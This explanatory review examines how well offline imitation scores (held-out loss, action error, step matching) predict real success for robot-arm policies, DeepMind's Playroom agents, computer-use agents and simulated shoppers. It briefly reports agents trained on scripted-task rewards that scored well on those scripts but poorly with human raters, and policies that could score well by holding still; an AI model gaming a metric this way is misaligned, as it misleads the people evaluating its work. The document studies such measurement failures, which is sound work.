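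Kripner and Straka (2026) measured success much more precisely in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*. They fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ to move a chess king between two named squares, using the same kind of arm as Cowling. They ran 1,000 trials of each model in a simulator, which reduces the margin of error to about 3 percentage points. The simulated demonstrations came from a program that imitates a human operator's errors and corrections, so these results are about imitating a program rather than people.

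With 100 demonstrations, held-out loss was lowest after about 2,000 training updates. No model succeeded before about 4,000 updates, so choosing by loss would have picked a policy that always failed. By the end of training the loss had more than doubled, but the policy succeeded in 10% of trials.

Action error fell steadily during training, but it could not separate good models from bad ones, and the number of demonstrations would have predicted success far better. After about 79,000 updates, the error was between 22 and 24 mm for all five training set sizes, from 100 to 10,000 demonstrations, while success ranged from 8% to 48%.

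Kripner and Straka's experiment may make action error look like a worse guide to success than it is. They finished training each model with a cool-down, gradually reducing the size of the updates to zero, which raised success rates by up to 31 percentage points. They measured success after the cool-down but measured loss and action error on the training run without it, so the errors of the finished models might have differed more. The cool-down also complicates choosing between checkpoints, because a checkpoint tested without it can perform much worse than the finished model would. With 10,000 demonstrations, the model succeeded in 49% of trials without the cool-down and 60% with it, after the same number of updates.

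None of these experiments tests whether the arm moves as a person would move it. Kripner and Straka come closest. They plot the gripper's paths as seen from above, and the trained policies' paths varied less than the human operator's.

### Scoring only the moments that matter

In the chess task, a grasp that is a few millimetres off topples the king, while the path the arm takes across the board hardly matters. Averaging the error over the whole movement gives both equal weight. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, propose scoring only the short stretches in which accuracy decides the outcome, such as grasping or inserting an object. An AI model that can interpret video marks these stretches in each held-out recording, using the same instructions for every task.

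Huang and colleagues also make two adjustments to the predictions. They average overlapping predictions for the same moment, as the robot's software does during a rollout, and they tolerate small differences in timing. For each marked frame, the error is

$$\ell=\min_{P}\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,q)\in P}\lVert \hat a_p-a_q\rVert^2$$

Here P matches each predicted step p, in order, with a demonstrated step q that is at most a set number of steps away. In the simulated tests this limit was one step, so a policy that closes the gripper one step late is not penalized. The final score is the median of these errors.

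The researchers tested the method on 49 simulated tasks, using 27 policies that varied in design, size, training time and amount of data. The new score had a rank correlation with success of −0.87, compared with −0.61 for ordinary squared error. Choosing the policy with the lowest ordinary error would have given a success rate 42.5 percentage points below that of the best policy, which the new score picked. Most of the improvement in correlation came from the marked stretches, which brought it to −0.78 without the two adjustments. Among five policies that differed only in how much data they had trained on, ordinary error tended to be higher for the more successful ones (+0.90), while the new score tended to be lower, as it should (−0.70).

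The figure of −0.87 may be slightly too favorable, because the settings Huang and colleagues used were also the best of those they tried on the same 27 policies. Other reasonable settings still beat ordinary error. The evidence from a real arm is weaker because each comparison involved only four policies, which a random score would rank perfectly one time in 24 on average. On pouring water and arranging a computer mouse, the new score ranked the policies perfectly in three of four comparisons, and ordinary error did so in one.

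On two other tasks, folding a towel and pulling out a plug, different people recorded the training and held-out demonstrations. Neither score was reliable on these tasks, and in one comparison both were better for the policy that succeeded less often. A policy that has learned one operator's style can score worse for not matching another's, even if it does the task equally well.

This method would not have shown that Cowling's robot arms stayed still, because grasping and inserting happen only after the arm has moved. It would at least have excluded the idle frames, on which a policy could score well by holding still.

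### What the score is still good for

Cowling's evidence comes from one task, one arm and one operator, and the comparison between policy types depends on how Cowling trained each one. In the companion paper, Cowling first fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ by training a set of added weights equal to 0.07% of the model, and the model succeeded in 4 of 110 rollouts. When Cowling instead trained 17% of the model's own weights on the same demonstrations, it succeeded in 130 of 200. Cowling also knew which model was running while scoring the rollouts, although a later check against the recordings changed only 27 of 1,340 results.

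Cowling still recommends held-out action error for finding broken training runs, which stand out from the others, and for deciding when to stop training. By this measure, ACT had almost stopped improving after 20% to 40% of its training, while Diffusion Policy with 100 or more demonstrations was still improving at the end. The advice on stopping is less well supported, because Cowling tested only final checkpoints on the bench, and it is unknown whether ACT's success levelled off when its error did. In the Hugging Face experiment, however, ACT kept getting better at the task while its loss barely moved.

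Cowling advises against using held-out scores to choose between seeds, fully trained checkpoints or types of policy, or to decide which models to test on the bench. Loss on the training data is even worse for comparing training sets of different sizes. A model trained on 12 demonstrations can fit them almost perfectly, so the least successful models had the lowest loss.

Bench reports should also separately state how often the arm started moving and how often it succeeded once it had. Recordings might also help estimate how often it starts. Cowling proposes showing each policy the opening frames of the held-out demonstrations, while the arm is still at rest, and checking whether the predicted actions would move it within a second. A policy would pass this check even if it moved the arm while the operator was still waiting, which ordinary action error counts as a mistake.

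## A simulated playroom: worse prediction, better help

Success is harder to define for a program that people can ask for anything in ordinary language than for a robot arm that has to drop a ball into a basket. In 2020, a group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained programs to follow such open-ended requests in a virtual room. The programs that helped people most were worse than simpler programs at predicting human actions held out from training.

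### The game and the recordings

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja et al., 2020) describes the Playroom, a simulated L-shaped room with randomly placed toys and furniture. People played in pairs. The setter received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", looked around and typed their own instruction. The solver had up to two minutes to carry it out or type an answer.

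The researchers recorded 610,608 episodes, about two years of play, and held out a random tenth for testing, so the same player could appear in both training and test data. Players did nothing in most frames, so before training the researchers cut every pause longer than two steps down to two, much as Cowling trimmed the idle openings from the robot recordings.

They trained several policies, which they call agents, to play both roles. Four matter most here:

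- The first learned by behavioural cloning alone.
- The second also had auxiliary objectives. It had to judge whether an instruction belonged with the images it saw, and whether an object such as a yellow duck was in view. Players type or grab only a few times per episode, so cloning alone gives little practice in connecting words with objects.
- The third added interactive training, in which one copy of the agent gave instructions and another carried them out. A second network rewarded the solver for behaviour that looked human.
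- The fourth replaced the setter with a replay of a human setter in half of these practice episodes, because an untrained setter often asks for impossible things.

### Rewarding behaviour that looks human

The reward comes from a method called generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced. It repeats four steps:

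1. The agent acts in the simulator, and the software logs what happens.
2. The second network, called the discriminator, receives a mixture of human and agent recordings and learns to estimate the probability D that a recording comes from a person.
3. At each step, the agent receives a reward of −ln(1 − D), which is higher the more human its behaviour looks.
4. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards, adjusts the agent to collect more reward over the steps that follow.

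If the discriminator sees equal amounts of both kinds of recording, its best possible estimate for a state s is

$$D(s)=\frac{p_{\text{person}}(s)}{p_{\text{person}}(s)+p_{\text{agent}}(s)}$$

where each p is how often the person or the agent visits that state. Take the cyclist who rides near the kerb in 1% of seconds, while her clone does so in 5%. Near the kerb, D is 0.01/0.06, or 0.17, and the reward is 0.18. Elsewhere D is 0.51 and the reward is 0.71. The clone therefore earns more by steering away from the kerb, even if no recording shows how to do it. If the clone visited every state as often as she does, D would be 0.5 everywhere and the discriminator could only guess.

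Ho and Ermon's discriminator takes states and actions together as input. The Playroom version receives only about one second of images and words, and the agent still learns which actions people take through cloning.

In Ho and Ermon's tests on simulated bodies, GAIL usually beat cloning. On a humanoid figure, cloning never got above 60% of the demonstrator's performance, while GAIL matched the demonstrator. The gap may be exaggerated because Ho and Ermon stopped training each clone when its held-out error stopped falling. Choosing policies by that rule gave poor results in several robot-arm experiments.

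GAIL did not work by itself in the Playroom. In a simpler test, where the agent had to put a named object on the bed, an agent trained with GAIL and auxiliary objectives but no cloning never improved on its random starting behaviour. An agent trained with cloning alone seemed to put random objects on the bed. Combining cloning, GAIL and auxiliary objectives worked best.

### Three measures that disagree

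Abramson and colleagues measured the log probability that each agent gave to held-out human actions, which is log loss with the sign reversed. They also scripted six tasks that software could score. Three involved movement (going somewhere, lifting an object, and putting one object near another), and three were questions about colour, existence and number.

The third measure was human judgement. The researchers replayed a human setter's recorded instruction, let the agent respond, and asked people to watch the video and mark it as a success or failure. They collected around 10,000 such verdicts per agent. The table averages the three scripted tasks of each kind:

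| Agent | Log probability of held-out actions | Scripted movement tasks | Scripted questions | Success judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | higher | 21% | 35% | 20% |
| Cloning with auxiliary objectives | higher | 40% | 49% | 37% |
| The same, plus interactive training | lower | 57% | 47% | 47% |
| The same, plus replayed setters | lower | 62% | 52% | 57% |
| People | – | 81% | 79% | over 90% |

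The paper plots the log probabilities as curves without giving exact values. Both agents with interactive training predicted the solver's movements worse than both agents without it, yet people judged them more successful. The best agent did about as well with live human setters, succeeding in 59% of episodes.

Interactive training mainly improved movement. Without replayed setters, it did not raise the average score on questions. Even the best agent answered only 28% of the counting questions correctly, the same as a cloned agent that could not see the room.

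People scored only about 80% on the scripted tasks, partly because they did not know the scripts' exact thresholds, such as "near" meaning within one metre. Human verdicts are also imperfect, but individual raters agreed with the majority about 90% of the time.

The researchers used the scripted scores to decide which training run to use and when to stop it, which favours agreement between those scores and human judgement. But they trained only two runs of each agent, so choosing between them is unlikely to explain a rise from 20% to 57%.

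The action rate may also affect the comparison of log probabilities. The agents trained with GAIL chose 15 actions per second, while cloning alone worked better at 30. If a player holds down a key for a second, only one of the 15 or 30 recorded steps contains a change of action, and the steps without a change are easier to predict. If each agent was scored at its own rate, that difference alone could make the agents trained with GAIL look worse at prediction.

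### How an agent can predict worse and help more

Even without that problem, there is good reason to expect the two measures to differ. Cloning trains the agent for exactly what the held-out score measures. Interactive training also trains it to earn reward, and the agent may give up some accuracy on recorded steps to earn more.

The agent also practises in states that its own actions lead to. If it picks up the wrong toy or walks into a corner, the reward encourages it to return to a situation people are often in. This reduces compounding error but hardly affects the held-out score.

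Finally, log probability gives every step the same weight. Solvers took an average of 28 seconds, or 420 steps at 15 per second. Suppose that a single step decides which toy the agent picks up:

| | Probability given to the human action on 419 routine steps | Probability given to the right toy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.109 |
| Agent B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.128 |

Agent A has the better log loss, but agent B picks up the right toy four times as often. DeepMind (2022) later gave a similar reason for moving beyond imitation learning, which it said "treats each moment of interaction as equal".

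### More competent, but less human-like?

Interactive training made the agents more competent. The log probabilities support the claim that it also made them less like people, but only for single actions in recorded states. The discriminator rewarded the agent for reaching situations that looked like those in human play, not for success itself, and the agent probably became more competent because the people it imitated usually succeeded. Its success rate rose from 20% to 57%, which made it more like people in at least that respect.

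The agents were still distinguishable from people. During training, the discriminator first got worse at telling the best agent from a person, then improved again. It may have relied on trivial visual differences, so its performance does not measure how human the behaviour would look to a person.

Abramson and colleagues also tracked how often the first object an agent lifted was the one the person had lifted in the same recorded episode. This comes closer to measuring how similar their choices are, but it also depends on the agent's competence. If a room contains one red duck and the setter asks for it, a match shows only that the agent understood. In one recorded episode, a setter asked for the object next to the magenta table, probably meaning a red aeroplane, and the solver lifted a blue keyboard also beside the table. Both objects fit the instruction, so the solver's choice can reveal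 a preference. A better test would use only ambiguous instructions like this one, put many people in the same simulated room, and compare how often people and agents choose each object.

Human judges could watch whole successful episodes, some by people and some by an agent, and say which were which. If they did no better than chance, the agent's successful behaviour would look human. The test would leave out failures because judges could otherwise identify the agent by its incompetence. The raters in 2020 instead judged whether the solver had done what the setter asked.

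A superficial likeness can also hide incompetence. When the agents played the setter, the one trained by cloning alone wrote instructions of about the same length and variety as the one with auxiliary objectives. But when the cloning-only agent mentioned a coloured object, that object was in the room only 24% of the time, compared with 66% for the agent with auxiliary objectives and 87% for people.

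### How the group evaluated later agents

The group trained its next agent, MIA, without a discriminator, using imitation and an auxiliary objective. According to *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), MIA succeeded in 75% of interactions with cooperative people. This result cannot be compared directly with the earlier 59%, because MIA had more recordings, a different design and a new environment with several rooms. But it does show that an agent can become fairly competent without interactive training.

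Testing an agent with live players was slow, taking about 2,200 five-minute episodes. It could also be unfair, because people tended to give weaker agents easier instructions. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced the Standardised Test Suite. The software replays a human episode up to a chosen moment, such as just after the instruction, and then the agent takes over. Raters watch the result and mark it as a success or failure. Each agent attempts each of 160 scenarios ten times, and the test needs less than a sixth of the human hours that live testing does.

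The researchers compared three measures with success in live play. The rank correlation was 0.46 for log probability, 0.64 for scripted tasks and 0.81 for the new test. These figures are rough, since the reported significance levels imply about 19 agents. The true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.75 for log probability, and from about 0.55 to 0.9 for the new test. Some agents also had obvious handicaps, such as a lack of vision. Log probability was mainly useful for identifying poor agents, since many of the good ones had almost the same score.

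The test suite is limited because the setter does nothing after the agent takes over, so the agent cannot ask a question and get a reply. Reaching the average human score is also a modest achievement, because people succeeded only about 73% of the time, although experts came close to 100%. When the researchers reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures, they attributed 41 to the rating, including ambiguous cases and overly strict verdicts.

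Human judgement then became part of training. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), people watched recorded episodes and marked moments at which the solver made progress or a mistake. From about 5.1 million marks, a network learned to give each moment a value U, so that

$$\Pr(\text{later moment is better})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U_{\text{later}}-U_{\text{earlier}})}}$$

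The agent's reward at each step was the increase in U. Unlike the 2020 discriminator, this reward favours progress on the task whether or not a person would have made it the same way. The agent also kept training on human recordings. It succeeded in 89% of live interactions, about 93% of the human rate, and was faster than an agent trained only by imitation.

For one task, building towers, the researchers twice collected new feedback and retrained the agent. After the second round, it succeeded more often than people did. Further gains in competence could therefore make it less human-like, but the success rate would show only an improvement.

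The researchers also trained agents using scores on the scripted tasks as the reward. These agents did well on the scripted tasks, but raters scored them poorly on a newer test suite of 162 scenarios. The scenarios came from people's attempts to challenge an agent. In 2020, scripted scores had ranked that year's agents in the same order as human judgement, but none of those agents had received the scores as a reward.

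## Computer-use agents: matching a recorded click when several would do

Computer-use agents follow the same kind of open-ended instructions as the Playroom agents, but on websites and apps. A person asks for a train ticket or a change to a spreadsheet, and the agent clicks and types until the job is done. Testing agents by letting them act is slow, because someone has to set up the programs and accounts, and websites keep changing. Developers therefore often score agents against recordings of people doing the same tasks.

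### Scoring a step and scoring a task

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,350 recordings from 137 websites. Paid workers proposed a task for a site and then demonstrated it in a browser, taking 7.3 actions on average. At each step, the agent receives the task, the current page and the worker's actions so far. It has to choose an element of the page, such as a button or a text box, and whether to click it, type in it or select an option from it.

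A step succeeds if both the element and the operation match the recording, including any typed text. Some agents look at a screenshot and answer with a point instead of naming an element. For these, *SeeClick* (2024) accepts any point inside the box around the recorded element. If $c_h$ is 1 when step h succeeds and 0 when it fails, a task with H steps has two scores:

$$\text{step success}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}c_h \qquad\qquad \text{task success}=\prod_{h=1}^{H}c_h$$

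Step success is top-1 accuracy under another name, while task success is 1 only if every step matches. Both are open-loop scores.

On new tasks from familiar websites, Deng and colleagues' model with the highest step success matched 52.0% of steps but only 5.2% of whole tasks. If its matches were independent across steps, it would match about 1% of seven-step tasks (0.52⁷), so its errors must have clustered in some tasks. A smaller model matched fewer steps (50.3%) but more whole tasks (7.1%). That is 18 of the 252 test tasks against 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

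Deng and colleagues also score the operation alone, using an F1 score that gives partial credit for typed text. *Ponder & Press* (2024) shows that a high score can be uninformative, because most recorded actions are clicks and a rule that always answers "click" scores over 80%. Deng and colleagues' model with the highest step success scored 75.7%, on a slightly different version of the data.

### Two good orders and one recording

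Suppose a railway website has a box for the starting station, a box for the destination and a search button. The worker filled in the start first, while the agent prefers to begin with the destination:

| Recorded page | Worker's action | Agent's action | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes empty | Fill in the start | Fill in the destination | no |
| Start filled in | Fill in the destination | Fill in the destination | yes |
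| Both boxes filled in | Click "search" | Click "search" | yes |

On the real website, this agent would find the train every time. Its step success is 67% and its task success is zero.

More boxes make the problem worse. If people fill in four boxes in random order, an agent that never makes a mistake has a one-in-four chance of matching the first choice, then one in three, then one in two, and is certain to match the last. Its average step success is 52%, and it matches the whole order one time in 24, or 4%. Deng and colleagues' model has almost the same scores. That is a coincidence, since most web pages leave less freedom than this form, but an agent with a step success of 52% and a task success of about 5% could be anything from flawless to poor. The order of the boxes sets a predictability ceiling, so another person filling in the form would score no better.

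Deng and colleagues accept equivalent elements on the same page, but acknowledge that a valid route nobody recorded counts as a failure. Ianta and Stroulia (2026) make the same criticism in *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents*. Correcting scoring faults can change results noticeably. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that Mind2Web underestimated its agent, and that the agent's element accuracy and task success rose by an average of 8% under an improved evaluation.

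Whole-task scores can therefore be too low, whereas prediction scores often made driving models and robot arms look better than they were. *UItron* (2025) tested agents on popular Chinese apps and found that the same model consistently completed more tasks in the live apps than on recordings. In a live app, the agent can take another route or go back after a mistake.

### Accepting several actions per step

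Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, tried to fix this problem with AgentNetBench, a set of 100 recorded tasks on Windows and macOS. The tasks average 17.6 steps. For each step, the researchers listed several acceptable actions by hand. The rules for a match depend on the kind of action:

- A click has to land inside a box around the target.
- For typed text, the score depends on the edit distance, the number of characters one would have to change to turn the agent's text into the expected text.
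- A keyboard shortcut has to be identical.
- A scroll has to start in the right area and go in the right direction.
- The agent has to declare the task finished at exactly the right step.

On the railway form, the researchers would accept either box at the first step, and the agent would get full marks. Accepting several actions works less well when they lead to different screens. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that sometimes reopened a closed browser tab with a keyboard shortcut and sometimes went through the history menu, which takes many more steps. Suppose the recording contains the shortcut, and the list of accepted actions also includes a click on the menu. The next recorded screen already shows the reopened tab, so an agent that chose the menu never has to find the tab in it, and could score perfectly even if it always gets lost in menus.

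The list also depends on the imagination of the people who wrote it. Any good action that they overlooked still counts as an error.

### Joining recordings into a graph

Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ElderBench*, let the agent's choice determine the next screen. They interviewed 28 older people in China about what they would like an agent to do on their phones. For 119 of the resulting tasks, annotators recorded several ways of doing each one. Software then merged the recordings in three steps:

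1. It compares the layout, text and other features of the recorded screens to find those that show the same state.
2. It turns each group of matching screens into one node of a graph.
3. It draws an arrow between two nodes wherever a person's action led from one to the other.

The agent starts at the first node and follows an arrow whenever its action matches one. Taps may be up to 50 pixels off, and typed text only has to be similar. The agent succeeds if it reaches the final node and declares the task finished.

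If one person fills in the start first and another fills in the destination first, their routes split at the empty form and rejoin at the completed one, and the agent can take either. A few recordings can therefore cover many routes. If a task has four such choices and the routes rejoin after each, two recordings that differ at every choice allow 2⁴ = 16 routes.

The graph still contains only screens that somebody recorded. If the agent opens a wrong menu that no annotator opened, the attempt fails, even if one tap on "back" would have corrected the mistake. A graph can therefore rarely test whether an agent recovers from its own errors, though it can test whether the agent finds a valid route.

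Zhan and colleagues tested another 130 tasks in live apps, with an AI model judging success. All nine models did better on these than on the graph tasks. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 76% of the live tasks and 16% of the graph tasks, while UI-Venus-1.5 completed 51% and 31%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the strict matching explains part of the gap, but the graph tasks also came from different apps, including payment and travel apps, and may have been harder. Running the same tasks both ways would show how much of the gap comes from the scoring.

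### From matched steps to completed tasks

Wang and colleagues compared scores on AgentNetBench with results on OSWorld-Verified, where agents operate real programs on a computer running Ubuntu. They report that, when agents have at most 15 steps per task, the two scores follow a power law:

$$S=c\,p^{k}$$

Here S is the share of tasks completed in closed loop, p is step success on the recordings, and c and k are fitted constants. A curve of this kind is plausible because an agent that needs k correct steps in a row, each with probability p, succeeds with probability $p^k$. Their results tables include five models with scores on both benchmarks:

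| Model | Step success on recordings | Tasks completed, 15 steps | Tasks completed, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% | 26.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% | 34.8% |

Fitting the curve to these five models at 15 steps gives a k of about 13 and a c of about 8, and the fitted curve accounts for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of S. This is weak evidence for the curve, because the models form two groups, general-purpose models that complete almost no tasks and specialised agents that complete about a quarter or more, and nearly any rising curve would pass close to both. The curve also cannot hold for much better agents, since it predicts that more than 100% of tasks succeed once step success passes 85%.

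Within the specialised group, OpenAI's agent and OpenCUA-7B swap places. The swap may be noise, because OpenCUA-7B's three runs at 15 steps ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%. Wang and colleagues add that their own models have an advantage on the recordings, because the recordings resemble the models' training data and use the same set of actions.

The step limit matters because AgentNetBench scores only the agent's first choice on each screen. A wrong first choice usually means failure when few steps are available, but an agent with more steps can notice the mistake and correct it. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the two scores to agree mainly when the limit is low. The results for their five models hardly show this effect, since at 100 steps the models' order is the same and the curve fits almost as well.

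Better evidence comes from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, which was tested only in closed loop. With 15 steps, it completed 31.2% of tasks, about as many as OpenCUA-32B. With 50 steps, it completed 43.9%, compared with 34.1% for OpenCUA-32B. Agents that perform equally well with few steps can therefore differ a lot in how well they use extra steps, and a score based on first choices does not measure this ability.

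*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) found a weaker link on phones. It scored six models on recordings and in AndroidWorld, a closed-loop benchmark of Android apps. Exact step matches accounted for 48% of the variation in task success. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking had the lowest step score, 54.5%, but completed 52% of the AndroidWorld tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-3B matched slightly more steps, 56.7%, but completed 13% of the tasks. A "semi-online" version of the step score accounted for 62% of the variation, but six models are too few to establish that it predicts success better. The models also came from different families, and Waymo's results suggest that the link may be stronger among models of one design.

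### Following a person's steps, or finding another way

Researchers can also let an agent act and then compare its route with a person's. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) did this in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, using WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. They completed 794 of the tasks themselves and wrote down every step.

They then ran two agents, both based on GPT-4o-mini. One chose a single action at a time, while the other wrote a complete plan before it began. In this study, step success is the share of the person's steps that the agent carried out at some point in its rollout, according to a language model that compared the two routes. Extra steps do not lower the score.

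| | Human steps matched, all tasks | Human steps matched, successful tasks | Average number of steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | – | – | 7.9 | – |
| One action at a time | 82% | 89% | 15.0 | 38.4% |
| Plan first | 58% | 63% | 20.2 | 36.3% |

The agent that matched more steps also completed more tasks, but it led by 24 percentage points on matched steps and by only 2 on completed tasks. With about 800 tasks, chance alone could produce a 2-point difference. The overall success rates of 38% and 36% also warrant caution, because Shahnovsky and Dror give rates below 13% for every individual site, and these cannot average to those totals. The planning agent did better on the map and the forum.

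On the tasks it completed, the planning agent matched only 63% of the person's steps. The averages imply that the other agent matched roughly 78% on tasks it failed. An agent can therefore complete a task without closely following the recorded route, or fail despite matching most of its steps.

For example, one task was to find the time needed to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to the airport. To make Harvard the new starting point, the person clicked "reverse directions", while the agent planned to type "Harvard University" into the box, which also works. The person had also switched the map to walking. The agent's plan left this out, so following it would give the wrong time for the first leg. Each omission counts as one missed step out of the person's eight, although only the missing switch to walking affects the answer.

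### Simulated shoppers

An alternative route is a real error if the aim is to predict what a particular person will do. Companies want such predictions so they can test a new page design on simulated customers before real ones see it.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, tested language models on 31,865 shopping sessions by 3,526 Amazon customers who had agreed to the recording. Every session begins with a search and ends when the customer buys something or closes the window. The model receives the text of the current page and the customer's earlier actions in the session, and must predict the next action. A prediction counts as correct only if the type of action, the button or link, and any search words all match exactly. The researchers compute accuracy for each session and then average over sessions, so that long sessions do not dominate.

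| Model | Exact matches | F1 for the session's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, prompted | 11.7% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 11.9% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 4.3% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on sessions | 16.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned with added reasoning | 17.3% | 33.9% |

Another language model produced the added reasoning by inventing explanations for the customers' actions. The models in the table date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

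A simple rule that always predicts the customer's next action will be to close the window would score higher than every prompted model in the study and come within about three points of the best fine-tuned one. Sessions average 7.2 actions, the test leaves out the first, and 86% of sessions end with the window closing, so the rule would match about 14% of actions (0.86/6.2). It would match somewhat more if session lengths vary, because it does best on short sessions.

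The outcome score has a similar problem. Only 14% of sessions ended in a purchase. If the test sessions had the same share and F1 measures how well the model identifies purchases, always predicting a purchase would give a precision of 14%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 24%. Every prompted model scores lower than that, and only the fine-tuned models clearly beat it.

*OPeRA* (2025) introduced a smaller collection of sessions from 51 shoppers, on which the scores were higher. Lu and colleagues report 21.3% exact matches and an outcome F1 of 51.2% for GPT-4.1. The fine-tuned Qwen model with reasoning reached 35.1% and 75.9%. But purchases were also far more common in this data. The filtered version has 321 purchase clicks in 527 sessions. If each click belonged to a different session, always predicting a purchase would give an outcome F1 of 76%.

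For all of these outcome scores, the model sees the customer's real session up to the last step. The scores therefore do not show whether a simulated customer, in a rollout from the first search, would buy as often as real customers do.

The prompted models' errors suggest that it would not. They bought too often and carried on when the customer had left. They also used filters heavily, while people preferred to search again, on average 2.8 times per session. When one customer searched for "tee conector", the fine-tuned model correctly predicted that they would fix the spelling, but Claude clicked on a product. Lu and colleagues suspect that developers train and test these models mainly on completing tasks, which for a shopping agent means buying something. If so, the training that makes an agent useful also makes it bad at imitating shoppers who are only browsing.

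Exact matching is also a harsh test for models of shoppers, since even the same person might not repeat a typing error or a stray click. Lu and colleagues propose giving partial credit for searches with the same meaning, and comparing how often each action occurs in simulated and real sessions. *Customer-R1* (2025) and *AlignUSER* (2026) already report both exact matches and whether the model predicted the right type of action, such as a click or a search.

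### Predicting how shoppers react to a change

*SimGym* (2026) tests likeness in a closed loop by comparing how simulated and real shoppers respond to changes in an online shop, so it doesn't need to match individual steps to a recorded route. For each of 50 shops, 600 simulated shoppers browse two versions of the site in a real browser. The researchers measure how the share of visits in which a shopper puts something in the basket differs between the versions. They then check whether this share changed in the same direction among real customers, and how closely the sizes of the simulated and real changes correlate across shops.

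Lu and colleagues consider language models too unreliable for comparing two designs, because small errors in behaviour could reverse the conclusion. But an earlier paper on the system, also called *SimGym* (2026), reports that agents can reliably predict the results. The disagreement is partly about what the task requires. A simulation can match few individual clicks and still predict which design sells more, provided its errors are about the same for both.

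A program can easily pass the direction test by luck in a single shop, so the number of shops matters. Random guessing would be right in about 25 of 50 shops, and a program would need to be right in about 33 to rule out chance. Neither the direction test nor the correlation reflects the overall level of buying. If simulated shoppers filled their baskets three times as often as real ones in both versions, every change could still have the right direction and the correlation could be perfect.
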